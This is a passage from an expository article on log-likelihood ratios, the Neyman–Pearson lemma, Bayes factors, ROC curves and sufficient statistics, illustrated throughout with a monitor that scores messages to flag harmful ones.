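# Log-likelihood ratios as optimal decision statistics, in theory, in classification and in safety monitoring

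## Two hypotheses, two errors and the likelihood ratio

The log-likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses account for the same observation. One divides the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true by its probability if the second is true, then takes the logarithm. Statisticians use it to test hypotheses. Radar engineers use it to tell an echo from noise, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use it to search for new particles, and AI safety researchers use it, or approximations to it, to detect harmful or abnormal behaviour in AI systems. In each case, someone must decide which of two hypotheses about the source of an observation to act on.

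The observation $x$ may be a single number, a list of measurements or the whole text of a conversation. The hypothesis $H_0$ is the ordinary state of affairs, and $H_1$ is whatever one wants to detect. For now both are *simple* hypotheses, which means that each fixes one complete probability distribution for the data. The probability of $x$ is $p_0(x)$ under $H_0$ and $p_1(x)$ under $H_1$. (If $x$ varies continuously, these are probability densities.) For example, "the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1" is a simple hypothesis, while "the scores follow a normal distribution with some mean above 0" is *composite* because it allows many distributions. Composite hypotheses bring additional difficulties.

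A detection rule assigns one of two actions, flag or don't flag, to every possible $x$. It has two error rates. The *false positive rate*, which statisticians also call the size of the test, is the probability of flagging when $H_0$ is true. The *recall*, or power, is the probability of flagging when $H_1$ is true, and the miss rate is one minus the recall. Either error is easy to eliminate on its own, by never flagging or by always flagging, but neither rule is useful. We therefore want to know how much recall a rule can achieve at a false positive rate we can tolerate.

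A *monitor* is any system that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations so that an operator can flag some of them. Suppose, for example, that a monitor gives each message a single score. Benign messages have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and harmful messages have scores that follow $N(2,1)$. If the operator flags every score above 1, the false positive rate is 15.9% and the recall is 84.1%. Real score distributions are never this simple or known exactly, but these make the arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

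Other rules have the same false positive rate. The operator could flag scores that are unusual in either direction, above 1.41 or below −1.41, and would again flag 15.9% of benign messages. But this rule catches only 72% of the harmful ones. Two rules with the same false positive rate can therefore catch different shares of harmful messages, which raises the question of whether some third rule catches more than either.

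### The question of 1933

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson posed that question in its general form. They asked which test, out of all those with the same chance of rejecting $H_0$ when it is true, has the smallest chance of accepting $H_0$ when $H_1$ is true. They doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false, so they looked instead for a "rule of behaviour" that would not lead its user wrong too often in the long run. Ronald Fisher, whose work on estimation had recently reshaped the field, tended to discuss tests in terms of $H_0$ alone. According to Bartlett's *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, Pearson got the idea of using explicit alternatives from a letter by the statistician W. S. Gosset, dated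 11 May 1926.

Neyman and Pearson thought mathematics could show how to control and minimise the risks of the two errors, but couldn't settle how to trade one against the other, so they left that decision to the user. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger that released criminals pose and current ethical views.

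### Likelihood and the likelihood ratio

The term "likelihood" is Fisher's. He defined it in 1921, according to *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?* (Edwards, 1997), and made it part of a general theory a year later in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922). The likelihood of a hypothesis is proportional to the probability of the actual observations if that hypothesis were true. It uses the same function $p(x)$ as before, but with $x$ fixed and the hypothesis varying, so likelihoods need not sum to one, whereas the probabilities of all values of $x$ under a single hypothesis must. In the monitor example, both hypotheses have likelihood 0.242 when the score is 1.

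A likelihood on its own means little. For a continuous score it depends even on the units: multiply every score by ten, and all the densities shrink to a tenth of what they were. The *likelihood ratio*

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

doesn't have this problem, because the factor cancels. Its natural logarithm is the *log-likelihood ratio*, or LLR, and the unit is the nat. A positive LLR favours $H_1$, a negative one favours $H_0$, and zero means that the observation is equally probable under both. (Readers who go back to the 1933 paper will find $p_0$ compared with a multiple of $p_1$, which is the same comparison the other way up.)

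For the monitor, the log density of a score is $-(x-2)^2/2$ under $H_1$ and $-x^2/2$ under $H_0$, apart from a constant that both share. Subtracting gives

$$\text{LLR}(x) = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2} = 2x-2.$$

The table sets out a few values, with the two error rates that follow from using each score as the cut-off.

| Score $x$ | LLR (nats) | Likelihood ratio | Benign messages scoring above $x$ | Harmful messages scoring above $x$ |
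|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.135 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | +2 | 7.39 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | +4 | 54.6 | 0.13% | 15.9% |

A score of 0 is about seven times as probable from a benign message as from a harmful one, which is moderate evidence against harm. At a score of 1, halfway between the two means, the LLR is zero and the score gives the operator no evidence either way. A score of 3 is about 55 times as probable from a harmful message as from a benign one, which is strong evidence of harm.

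A score of −3 is very good evidence that the message is benign, even though benign messages produce it exactly as rarely as they produce +3. The LLR at −3 is −8, so benign messages produce that score about 3,000 times as often as harmful ones do. Anyone who looked only at $H_0$ would miss this difference and find the two scores equally suspicious. In practice, Gosset's suggestion means that an observation that is improbable under $H_0$ is evidence against $H_0$ only if some rival hypothesis makes it more probable.

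### From the ratio to the probability of a hypothesis

The likelihood ratio of 55 above means that the data are 55 times as probable if the message is harmful as if it is benign. It doesn't mean that the message is 55 times as likely to be harmful as benign, although the probability of each hypothesis given the data is what the operator would usually like to know. Fisher described this mistake in general terms. If a result could have come from either of two conditions, X and Y, then treating the likelihood ratio as the ratio of their probabilities assumes that X and Y were equally probable before anyone saw the result. He called this assumption entirely arbitrary. The answer it gives also depends on how the conditions are divided, since splitting X into two sub-cases that make no difference to the result, and giving each the same weight as Y, doubles the ratio in favour of X.

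Bayes' rule puts the missing ingredient back. For each hypothesis,

$$P(H_1\mid x)=\frac{p_1(x)\,P(H_1)}{p(x)},\qquad P(H_0\mid x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,P(H_0)}{p(x)},$$

where $P(H_1)$ and $P(H_0)$ are the probabilities before the observation and $p(x)$ is the overall probability of $x$, whichever hypothesis is true. Divide the first equation by the second, and $p(x)$ drops out:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid x)}{P(H_0\mid x)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}\times\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

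The left side is the posterior odds, and the first factor on the right is the prior odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{posterior log odds} = \text{prior log odds} + \text{LLR}.$$

So the LLR is the amount by which an observation should move one's log odds, whatever they were to begin with. If half of all messages are harmful, the prior log odds are 0, a score of 4 raises them to 4, and the message is harmful with probability 98%. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the prior log odds are −6.9, the same score raises them to −2.9, and the probability is about 5%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases. The probabilities differ because of the base rate, the share of harmful messages in the traffic, which can't be determined from the monitor's score.

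Alan Turing arrived at this method in 1940. The statistician I. J. Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, reports that Turing called the ratio of posterior to prior odds the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. Its logarithm became known as the "weight of evidence". Turing used base 10 and named the unit a ban, with a tenth of it a deciban, so the score of 3 corresponds to about 17 decibans. Philosophers and statisticians now mostly call Turing's factor the Bayes factor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* does.

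The terms "Bayes factor" and "likelihood ratio" aren't always interchangeable. Good pointed out that the two are equal when both hypotheses are simple. Elsewhere, "likelihood ratio" often means a different quantity, the ratio of *maximum* likelihoods, which uses the distribution under each hypothesis that best fits the observed data.

### Adding up evidence

Logarithms are useful when there is more than one observation. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent under both hypotheses, their joint probability is $p_1(x_1)\,p_1(x_2)$ under $H_1$ and $p_0(x_1)\,p_0(x_2)$ under $H_0$. The ratio for the pair is then the product of the two separate ratios, so the LLR for the pair is the sum of the two LLRs. Suppose an account sends three messages, either all benign or all harmful, with scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The LLRs are +1, −1 and +3, which sum to +3, so the three scores together are about 20 times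 as probable from a harmful account as from a benign one.

Independence has to hold under each hypothesis separately. The observations can still be correlated in traffic that mixes the two kinds, and they usually will be. If one message from an account scores high, the next probably will too, because the account is more likely to be a harmful one. Adding the LLRs is still correct in that case, but not if the observations remain dependent once the hypothesis is fixed. In the extreme case, the second observation is a copy of the first, so the LLR for the pair is just the LLR for the first, and adding the two counts the same evidence twice. Two monitors that read the same message and tend to make the same mistakes fall between this extreme and independence.

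### The average log-likelihood ratio

Before an observation arrives its LLR is unknown, but one can ask what it will be on average. If $H_1$ is true, the average is

$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)=\int p_1(x)\,\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx,$$

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete data. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of $p_1$ from $p_0$. It bears the names of Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, for the problem of discriminating between statistical populations.

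The KL divergence is never negative, because $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$. Setting $t = p_0(x)/p_1(x)$ and averaging over $p_1$ makes the right side at most $1-1=0$, so the average of $\log(p_0/p_1)$ is at most zero and the average of $\log(p_1/p_0)$ is at least zero. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Good credits Turing with the corresponding statement about evidence, that the expected log factor for a true hypothesis is positive unless the experiment is irrelevant to it. If $H_0$ is true instead, the average LLR is $-D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)$, so the evidence favors $H_0$ on average.

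The monitor gives harmful messages an average score of 2, so their average LLR is $2\times 2-2=2$ nats. Benign messages have an average LLR of −2 nats. The KL divergence is therefore 2 nats in both directions.

This symmetry is specific to the example. Suppose a phrase occurs in half of harmful messages and in 1% of benign ones, and the operator records only whether it is present. The KL divergence of harmful from benign is then 1.61 nats, while that of benign from harmful is 0.64. The phrase is strong evidence of harm, but its absence is only weak evidence that a message is benign, so evidence accumulates faster on average from harmful messages than from benign ones.

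In the running example, the LLR of a harmful message has a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 2, and 16% of harmful messages have a negative LLR, which favors the wrong hypothesis. For nine independent messages from a harmful account, the total LLR has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 6, so it is negative only about once in 700 cases. Errors become rarer with more messages because the mean of the total grows in proportion to the number of messages, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

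When both hypotheses are simple, statisticians call the LLR optimal and sufficient. Optimal means that a rule that flags when the LLR exceeds a threshold has the highest recall of any rule with the same false positive rate. Sufficient means that once one knows the LLR, nothing else in $x$ helps to tell which hypothesis is true.

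## Why a threshold on the ratio is the best rule

Neyman and Pearson answered their own question with a result that statisticians now call the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To state it in full we need rules that can decide by chance. Let $\phi(x)$ be the probability that a rule flags the observation $x$. An ordinary rule has $\phi(x)=1$ for the observations it flags and $\phi(x)=0$ for the rest, while a randomised rule can also take values in between. The two rates are averages of $\phi$:

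$$\text{FPR}(\phi)=\int \phi(x)\,p_0(x)\,dx,\qquad \text{recall}(\phi)=\int \phi(x)\,p_1(x)\,dx,$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. A *likelihood ratio test* with threshold $k\ge 0$ is the rule

$$\phi^*(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_1(x)>k\,p_0(x)\\ \gamma & \text{if } p_1(x)=k\,p_0(x)\\ 0 & \text{if } p_1(x)<k\,p_0(x)\end{cases}$$

for some fixed probability $\gamma$. The lemma is that if this test has false positive rate $\alpha$, then no rule with a false positive rate of $\alpha$ or less has higher recall.

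### The proof

Let $\phi$ be any competing rule whose false positive rate is at most $\alpha$, and consider the product

$$\big(\phi^*(x)-\phi(x)\big)\big(p_1(x)-k\,p_0(x)\big)$$

for one observation at a time. If $p_1(x)>k\,p_0(x)$, the second bracket is positive. The ratio test flags $x$ with certainty, and $\phi(x)$ can't exceed 1, so the first bracket is positive or zero. If $p_1(x)<k\,p_0(x)$, the second bracket is negative. The ratio test never flags $x$, so the first bracket is negative or zero, and the product is again positive or zero. At a tie the second bracket is zero, and so is the product.

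Since the product is never negative, neither is its integral over all $x$. Multiplying out the brackets and integrating each term gives

$$\text{recall}(\phi^*)-\text{recall}(\phi)\;\ge\; k\,\big[\text{FPR}(\phi^*)-\text{FPR}(\phi)\big].$$

The right side is at least zero, because $\phi^*$ has false positive rate $\alpha$ and $\phi$ has at most $\alpha$. So the ratio test has at least as much recall as $\phi$. The argument doesn't require normal distributions, independent measurements or a numerical $x$, so $x$ can be the text of a conversation.

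A ratio test exists for any false positive rate $\alpha$ the operator wants. As $k$ falls from a very high value, the share of benign observations with a ratio above $k$ rises from zero. If the share rises smoothly, it passes through $\alpha$. If many benign observations have the same ratio, the share may jump over $\alpha$, in which case we set $k$ to that ratio and choose $\gamma$ to flag just enough of the tied observations to reach $\alpha$. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (Efendi, Dulek and colleagues, 2026) includes this existence result in its statement of the lemma. It also includes a uniqueness result, which says that any other equally good rule can differ from the ratio test only at ties or on observations with probability zero.

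### Spending a false-alarm budget

The lemma is easier to understand if you think of the false positive rate as a budget. *Neyman-Pearson Part 1* (Brown, 2011) compares the problem to buying as many calories as possible with \$5. A shop sells a box of crackers (\$1, 60 calories), a candy bar (\$2, 200 calories), a bag of chips (\$2, 160 calories) and a bag of nuts (\$3, 270 calories). The shopper should buy the items in order of calories per dollar, highest first, until the money runs out. The candy bar and the nuts use up the \$5 and provide 470 calories. If the shop has two candy bars, the shopper should buy both and spend the last dollar on a third of a bag of nuts, for a total of 490 calories.

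In detection, each possible observation is an item. Its price is its probability under $H_0$, its value is its probability under $H_1$, and its value per unit of price is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a monitor gives each message one of four labels, with these made-up frequencies:

| Label | Share of benign messages | Share of harmful messages | Likelihood ratio | FPR if flagged down to here | Recall if flagged down to here |
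|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1% | 25% | 25 | 1% | 25% |
| High | 4% | 35% | 8.75 | 5% | 60% |
| Medium | 15% | 25% | 1.67 | 20% | 85% |
| Low | 80% | 15% | 0.19 | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 5%, the operator flags the "severe" and "high" messages and catches 60% of the harmful ones. With a budget of 4%, the operator flags every "severe" message and a random three-quarters of the "high" ones, and catches 51% of the harmful ones.

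Few operators would want to toss a coin to decide whether to flag a message, but without randomisation the ratio test may no longer be the best way to use the budget. With a budget of 4%, the operator can flag either the "severe" label, which catches 25% of harmful messages, or the "high" label, which catches 35%, but not both. The best rule without randomisation would therefore flag "high" messages and ignore "severe" ones. In practice the operator would do better to raise the budget to 5% or replace the labels with a finer score. If the likelihood ratio varies continuously, ties have probability zero and randomisation is unnecessary.

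Neyman and Pearson's proof used a swap of this kind. They compared the set of observations that the ratio test flags with any other set that has the same false positive rate, and removed the observations the two sets share. The remainders have equal probability under $H_0$. But the ratio is at least $k$ for every observation left in the ratio test's set and at most $k$ for every observation left in the other set. The ratio test's remainder is therefore at least as probable under $H_1$ as the other remainder.

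In the running example of $N(0,1)$ against $N(2,1)$, the LLR is $2x-2$, which rises with the score, so the ratio test flags high scores. A false positive rate of 1% puts the cut-off at 2.33, where the LLR is 2.65 and the likelihood ratio is 14.2. The recall is 37%, so the test misses 63% of harmful messages. No rule that uses only this score can miss fewer without flagging more than 1% of benign messages.

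### Costs and prior probabilities

*Neyman-Pearson and Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Hardt, 2020) derives the same test by penalising false positives instead of limiting them, maximising recall minus $k$ times the false positive rate. Flagging $x$ adds $p_1(x)-k\,p_0(x)$ to this objective, so one flags $x$ whenever that quantity is positive, which means whenever $p_1(x)/p_0(x) > k$. The threshold $k$ is the amount of extra recall that would justify one extra unit of false positive rate.

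An operator who knows the prior probabilities and the costs of errors can work out what this price should be. Let $c_{\text{FA}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. After observing $x$, the operator expects flagging to cost $P(H_0\mid x)\,c_{\text{FA}}$ and not flagging to cost $P(H_1\mid x)\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

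$$P(H_1\mid x)\,c_{\text{miss}} > P(H_0\mid x)\,c_{\text{FA}}.$$

Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\text{LLR}(x)>\log\frac{c_{\text{FA}}\,P(H_0)}{c_{\text{miss}}\,P(H_1)}.$$

If correct decisions also have costs, one replaces $c_{\text{FA}}$ and $c_{\text{miss}}$ by the *extra* cost of each error over the corresponding correct decision.

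The two costs often differ greatly. In the medical example in MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015), a false positive leads to further tests until a doctor realises that the patient is healthy, while a miss may let a serious but treatable disease get worse. The next table shows how much such differences matter in the running example.

| Share of harmful messages | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | LLR threshold | Score cut-off | FPR | Recall |
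|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 6.91 | 4.45 | 0.0004% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

When harmful messages are rare and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, flagging almost nothing minimizes the expected loss. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, weighting misses 999 times as heavily as false alarms exactly offsets the rarity and restores the original threshold. The priors and losses appear only on the right side of the inequality, so changing them moves the threshold but doesn't change the statistic. One team can therefore build a monitor that computes the LLR, and operators with different traffic and priorities can each choose a threshold without rebuilding it.

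Many operators would rather set a maximum rate for one type of error than state how bad each type is. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2011) describe this as sometimes the more natural choice. However, the maximum still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the running example, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 14.2. If one message in a thousand is harmful, an operator who chooses this rate is acting as if one miss were as bad as about 70 false alarms.

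A fixed budget can also lead to strange decisions when there is a lot of data. Consider nine independent messages from one account. If the account is benign, their total LLR has a mean of −18 and a standard deviation of 6, so it exceeds −4.0 with probability 1%. The best test with a 1% budget therefore flags every account above −4.0, including accounts whose messages are 50 times as probable if the account is benign. As the lemma guarantees, this rule has the highest recall at that false positive rate. But recall is already almost 100%, so most of the false positives in the budget add very little recall. A threshold based on costs would stay fixed as messages accumulated, and both error rates would fall.

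### The ROC curve

A *receiver operating characteristic* curve, or ROC curve, plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, study the set of all pairs of error rates that a rule can achieve. The set is convex because an operator can choose between two rules by tossing a biased coin, which reaches any point on the line segment between them. By the lemma, the ratio tests form the set's upper boundary when the vertical axis is recall. (Mullhaupt and Peng plot misses instead, so their boundary is the best possible ROC curve turned upside down.) The same tests with every decision reversed are the worst possible rules, and they form the lower boundary. Rules that ignore $x$ and flag a fixed share of messages at random lie on the diagonal.

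The slope of the upper boundary at each point is the likelihood ratio at the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold slightly from $k$, the test also flags observations whose ratio is just below $k$. These observations are about $k$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$, so recall rises by about $k$ times as much as the false positive rate does. In the running example, the slope is 14.2 at a false positive rate of 1% and 1 at 15.9%. For the monitor with four labels, the boundary consists of four straight segments whose slopes are the four ratios in the table. The boundary never gets steeper from left to right, because moving right means accepting lower ratios.

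This also gives a picture of the Bayes rule. Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope $c_{\text{FA}}P(H_0)/\big(c_{\text{miss}}P(H_1)\big)$, and higher lines have lower expected cost. The best achievable point is where the highest line that still touches the curve meets it, and the curve's slope there equals the Bayes threshold. Changing the prior tilts the lines and moves this point. Mullhaupt and Peng note that the smallest achievable error probabilities for all possible priors together determine the whole boundary.

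People often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. In the running example, the difference between the two scores is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so the area is 0.92. This is much higher than the same monitor's recall of 37% because the area averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and most of those rates are far higher than any operator would accept.

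### When high scores are not the suspicious ones

In the running example, the LLR increases with the score, so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the LLR. A monitor doesn't have to output the LLR itself. Any score that ranks observations in the same order has the same ROC curve, though many scores rank them differently.

Suppose benign scores follow $N(0,1)$ as before, while harmful scores have the same mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Harmful scores could look like this if some harmful messages were blatant and others carefully disguised to look bland. The LLR is now

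$$\text{LLR}(x)=-\frac{x^2}{8}-\log 2+\frac{x^2}{2}=\frac{3x^2}{8}-0.69.$$

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) here depends on the score $x$ only through $x^2$, so scores of +3 and −3 are equally strong evidence of harm, with an LLR of 2.7. A score of 0 is evidence that the message is benign. At a false positive rate of 5%, the ratio test flags scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 and catches about 33% of harmful messages. An operator who flagged only high scores would need a cut-off of 1.64 for the same false positive rate, and would catch about 21%.

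The raw score looks even worse when judged by the area under its ROC curve. A random harmful message scores higher than a random benign one exactly half the time, so the area is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. Anyone who judged the monitor by that number would discard it, yet using the absolute value of the same score raises the area to 0.70. The raw score's curve also falls below the diagonal for cut-offs below zero, which is a sign that something is wrong, because the ROC curve of a true ratio test never does this.

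The problem remains when the mean also shifts. If harmful scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, high scores are the more common sign of harm, but very low scores are also evidence of it. A score of −4, for example, has an LLR of +2.8. The LLR of two normal distributions with different variances is quadratic in $x$, so it always has a turning point.

Neyman and Pearson worked through a similar case in which several measurements come from a normal distribution with a known mean, and the question is whether its standard deviation is larger than a given value. The best test uses the average squared distance from the known mean, but they suspected that statisticians had often used the ordinary sample variance, which measures distance from the sample's own mean. With five observations, a false positive rate of 1% and a true standard deviation twice the value under $H_0$, the best test misses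 42% of the time and the test based on the sample variance misses 49%. The sample variance looks sensible, and it does worse only because it ignores the known mean.

### What the lemma assumes about the hypotheses

The lemma applies to two simple hypotheses, but its conclusion sometimes extends to a range of alternatives. The cut-off of 2.33 in the running example came from the benign distribution alone. It would be the same if harmful scores had a mean of 1 or 3, because the LLR increases with the score for any positive mean. The operator can therefore use the best rule without knowing the mean harmful score, although recall will depend on it. Neyman and Pearson found that no single test is best if the mean might be either higher or lower than under $H_0$, because the best test flags the upper tail against a higher mean and the lower tail against a lower one. Choosing a test then requires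 a further criterion. For example, *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (2025) considers tests that maximise an average, over the possible alternatives, of some function of recall.

The lemma also assumes that both distributions are known. An error in either can misplace the threshold, so that the false positive rate isn't what the operator intended. If the true standard deviation of benign scores is 1.2 rather than 1, the cut-off of 2.33 flags 2.6% of benign messages instead of 1%. The operator can fix this without any harmful examples, by taking a large sample of benign messages and choosing the cut-off that 1% of them exceed. An error can also put observations in the wrong order, which lowers recall at every false positive rate. Fixing that requires a better estimate of the ratio, because no choice of threshold can correct the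 order.

### What it assumes about the goal

The remaining assumption is that only the error rates matter. Neyman and Pearson wrote that if an error is unavoidable, it makes no difference which sample it falls on. They added in a footnote that this might change if someone were going to use the accepted samples and discard the others.

For a monitor, the harm from a miss often depends on the message. A request for help with petty fraud and a request for help with a nerve agent may have the same LLR, but missing the second is more harmful. The derivation of the Bayes rule still works with $c_{\text{miss}}(x)$ in place of $c_{\text{miss}}$, but the threshold then varies from one message to another. If a miss on one topic is 100 times as harmful as a miss on another, its threshold should be 4.6 nats lower. A single threshold on the LLR would then be the wrong rule, even with perfect knowledge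 of both distributions.

Suppose now that all misses are equally bad, and so are all false alarms, but the goal is more complicated than a weighted sum of the two rates. Some ratio test will still be optimal for most goals that anyone would choose. By the lemma, for any rule there is a ratio test with the same false positive rate and at least as much recall. Switching to that test loses nothing if extra recall at the same false positive rate never makes things worse. This condition holds for precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful), the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and the larger of the two expected costs, which MIT's notes suggest one might want to minimise.

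The exceptions must therefore be criteria under which more errors can be an improvement. There is a literature on such criteria, which starts from prospect theory, the account of how people actually choose under uncertainty that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people act as if a probability $p$ were really

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\vartheta}}{\big(p^{\vartheta}+(1-p)^{\vartheta}\big)^{1/\vartheta}}.$$

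With $\vartheta=1$ there is no distortion. The median estimate for people is about 0.69, which makes small probabilities seem larger than they are and large ones seem smaller. Efendi and colleagues define the *behavioural utility* of a decision rule as the sum, over the four possible outcomes (a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct pass), of each outcome's distorted probability times its perceived value. They then ask which rule gives the highest total.

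Gezici and Varshney (2018) show in *On the Optimality of Likelihood Ratio Test* that, when $w$ is increasing, a single ratio test is optimal if the decision-maker perceives one choice as a gain and the other as a loss under at least one of the two hypotheses. For such $w$, the test can be suboptimal only if, under each hypothesis, the right and wrong decisions feel like two gains or two losses of different sizes. The proof reuses the inequality from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

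In one of Efendi and colleagues' examples, the decision-maker receives two yes-or-no reports and values correct decisions at 1.1 and 1, but still values a miss at 0.6 and a false alarm at 0.5. With $\vartheta=0.45$, the utility-maximising rule has a utility of 0.8181, while the best single ratio test reaches 0.8155, or 0.8105 if it can't randomise. These gaps are small, but the utility-maximising rule makes more errors of both kinds than the best ratio test. Its false positive rate is 17% and its miss rate is 24.9%, compared with 13% and 16.3% for the ratio test.

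Their example with normal distributions shows why this happens. Benign scores follow $N(0,1)$, harmful ones follow $N(m,1)$, and $\vartheta$ is 0.5. For $m$ up to 2, a single ratio test is optimal. As $m$ grows beyond 2, the hypotheses become *easier* to tell apart, but the best single ratio test without randomisation falls further short of the optimum. With the values they chose, the decision-maker prefers a false positive rate of about 20% and a miss rate of about one in eight, because errors have positive value and the decision-maker overweights their small probabilities. When $m$ is 3, a ratio test with a 20% false positive rate misses only 1.5% of harmful messages, fewer than the decision-maker prefers. Using the reversed test, which flags the *least* suspicious scores, about one time in nine and the ratio test otherwise raises the miss rate to the preferred level.

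Gezici and Varshney report a larger gap for normal distributions with means 0 and 1.5, where the best ratio test has a behavioural risk (the same kind of sum, but for costs) of 0.2864. A mixture that runs the test backwards 37% of the time lowers the risk by 11%, to 0.2545. But they set the distortion parameter $\vartheta$ to 2, which makes small probabilities count for *less* than they should, the opposite of the usual human pattern. In the example where Efendi and colleagues use the median human value of 0.69, a single randomised ratio test is optimal. This doesn't prove that people never have preferences for which no single ratio test is optimal, because the result depends on the perceived values as well as on $\vartheta$. Still, an operator who cares about the actual number of harmful messages missed seems to have little reason to adopt any of these rules.

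The likelihood ratio keeps part of its role even under these criteria. *Optimal Decision Rules for Simple Hypothesis Testing under General Criterion* (Dulek, Ozturk and Gezici, 2018) proves that for any function of the error probabilities, some mixture of a few ratio-based rules is optimal. In the paper's most extreme example, the lowest risk without randomisation is 0.1901. Mixing two rules reduces it to 0.0422, and mixing three to 0.0400. With two hypotheses, the ROC plot shows why such mixtures are enough. Any achievable point lies on a vertical line between a ratio test and a reversed ratio test with the same false positive rate, so choosing randomly between the two tests can reach it. A decision-maker with such a criterion may need several thresholds and randomisation, but needs nothing from $x$ except its likelihood ratio.

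## What it means that the ratio is sufficient

A monitor that stores only the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of each message discards everything else about it, including its wording, language and topic. If the LLR is *sufficient*, none of the discarded material helps to tell whether $H_0$ or $H_1$ is true. This claim about information needs its own proof, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma is only about error rates.

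Fisher introduced the idea in 1922 while explaining the purpose of statistics. Most data sets are too large to take in, so the statistician replaces them with a few numbers that should contain as much of the relevant information as possible, ideally all of it. He called a statistic, meaning any quantity calculated from the data, sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown value. In one of his examples, the standard deviation of a normal population is estimated from either the average distance to the mean or the average *squared* distance. Both methods approach the right answer as the sample grows, but the first needs 14% more observations to match the precision of the second. Fisher had proved that the average squared distance contains all the relevant information in the sample.

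The modern definition replaces "adds nothing" with a statement about conditional probability. A statistic $T(x)$ is sufficient for a set of hypotheses if, once we know the value of $T$, the distribution of $x$ is the same under all of them. A textbook chapter, *Optimal Inferences*, illustrates this with two hypotheses and four possible observations:

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
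| Probability under $H_0$ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Probability under $H_1$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

Let $T$ record only whether the observation was 1. If it was, $T$ tells us the whole observation. If it wasn't, then 2, 3 and 4 each have probability 1/3 whichever hypothesis is true, so finding out which of them occurred gives no further evidence about the hypotheses. Someone who knew only $T$ could produce a substitute observation by keeping a 1 as it is and otherwise rolling a fair three-sided die to choose among 2, 3 and 4. The substitute would have the same distribution as the original under either hypothesis. The observations that $T$ merges are those with the same likelihood ratio.

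### The factorisation theorem

Checking conditional distributions directly can be hard. Dudley (2013), in *Sufficiency*, recommends looking for a factorisation instead. The theorem is that $T$ is sufficient exactly when the probability of $x$ under each hypothesis $H_i$ has the form

$$p_i(x)=g_i\big(T(x)\big)\,h(x),$$

where $h$ is the same for every hypothesis and $g_i$ depends on the data only through $T$.

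For discrete data the proof is short. Suppose the factorisation holds, and consider all the observations for which $T$ has some value $t$. They share the factor $g_i(t)$, so it cancels when we divide by their total probability:

$$P_i(x\mid T=t)=\frac{g_i(t)\,h(x)}{\sum_{y:\,T(y)=t}g_i(t)\,h(y)}=\frac{h(x)}{\sum_{y:\,T(y)=t}h(y)}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on $i$, so $T$ is sufficient. For the converse, suppose $T$ is sufficient. With $t=T(x)$, $p_i(x)$ always equals $P_i(T=t)\,P_i(x\mid T=t)$. The second factor is the same under every hypothesis, so we can take it as $h$ and the first as $g_i$. Neyman published an early form of the theorem in 1935. According to Dudley's earlier lecture notes, *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage extended it in 1949, and Raghu Raj Bahadur removed a remaining restriction in 1954.

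As an example, take $n$ independent scores from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

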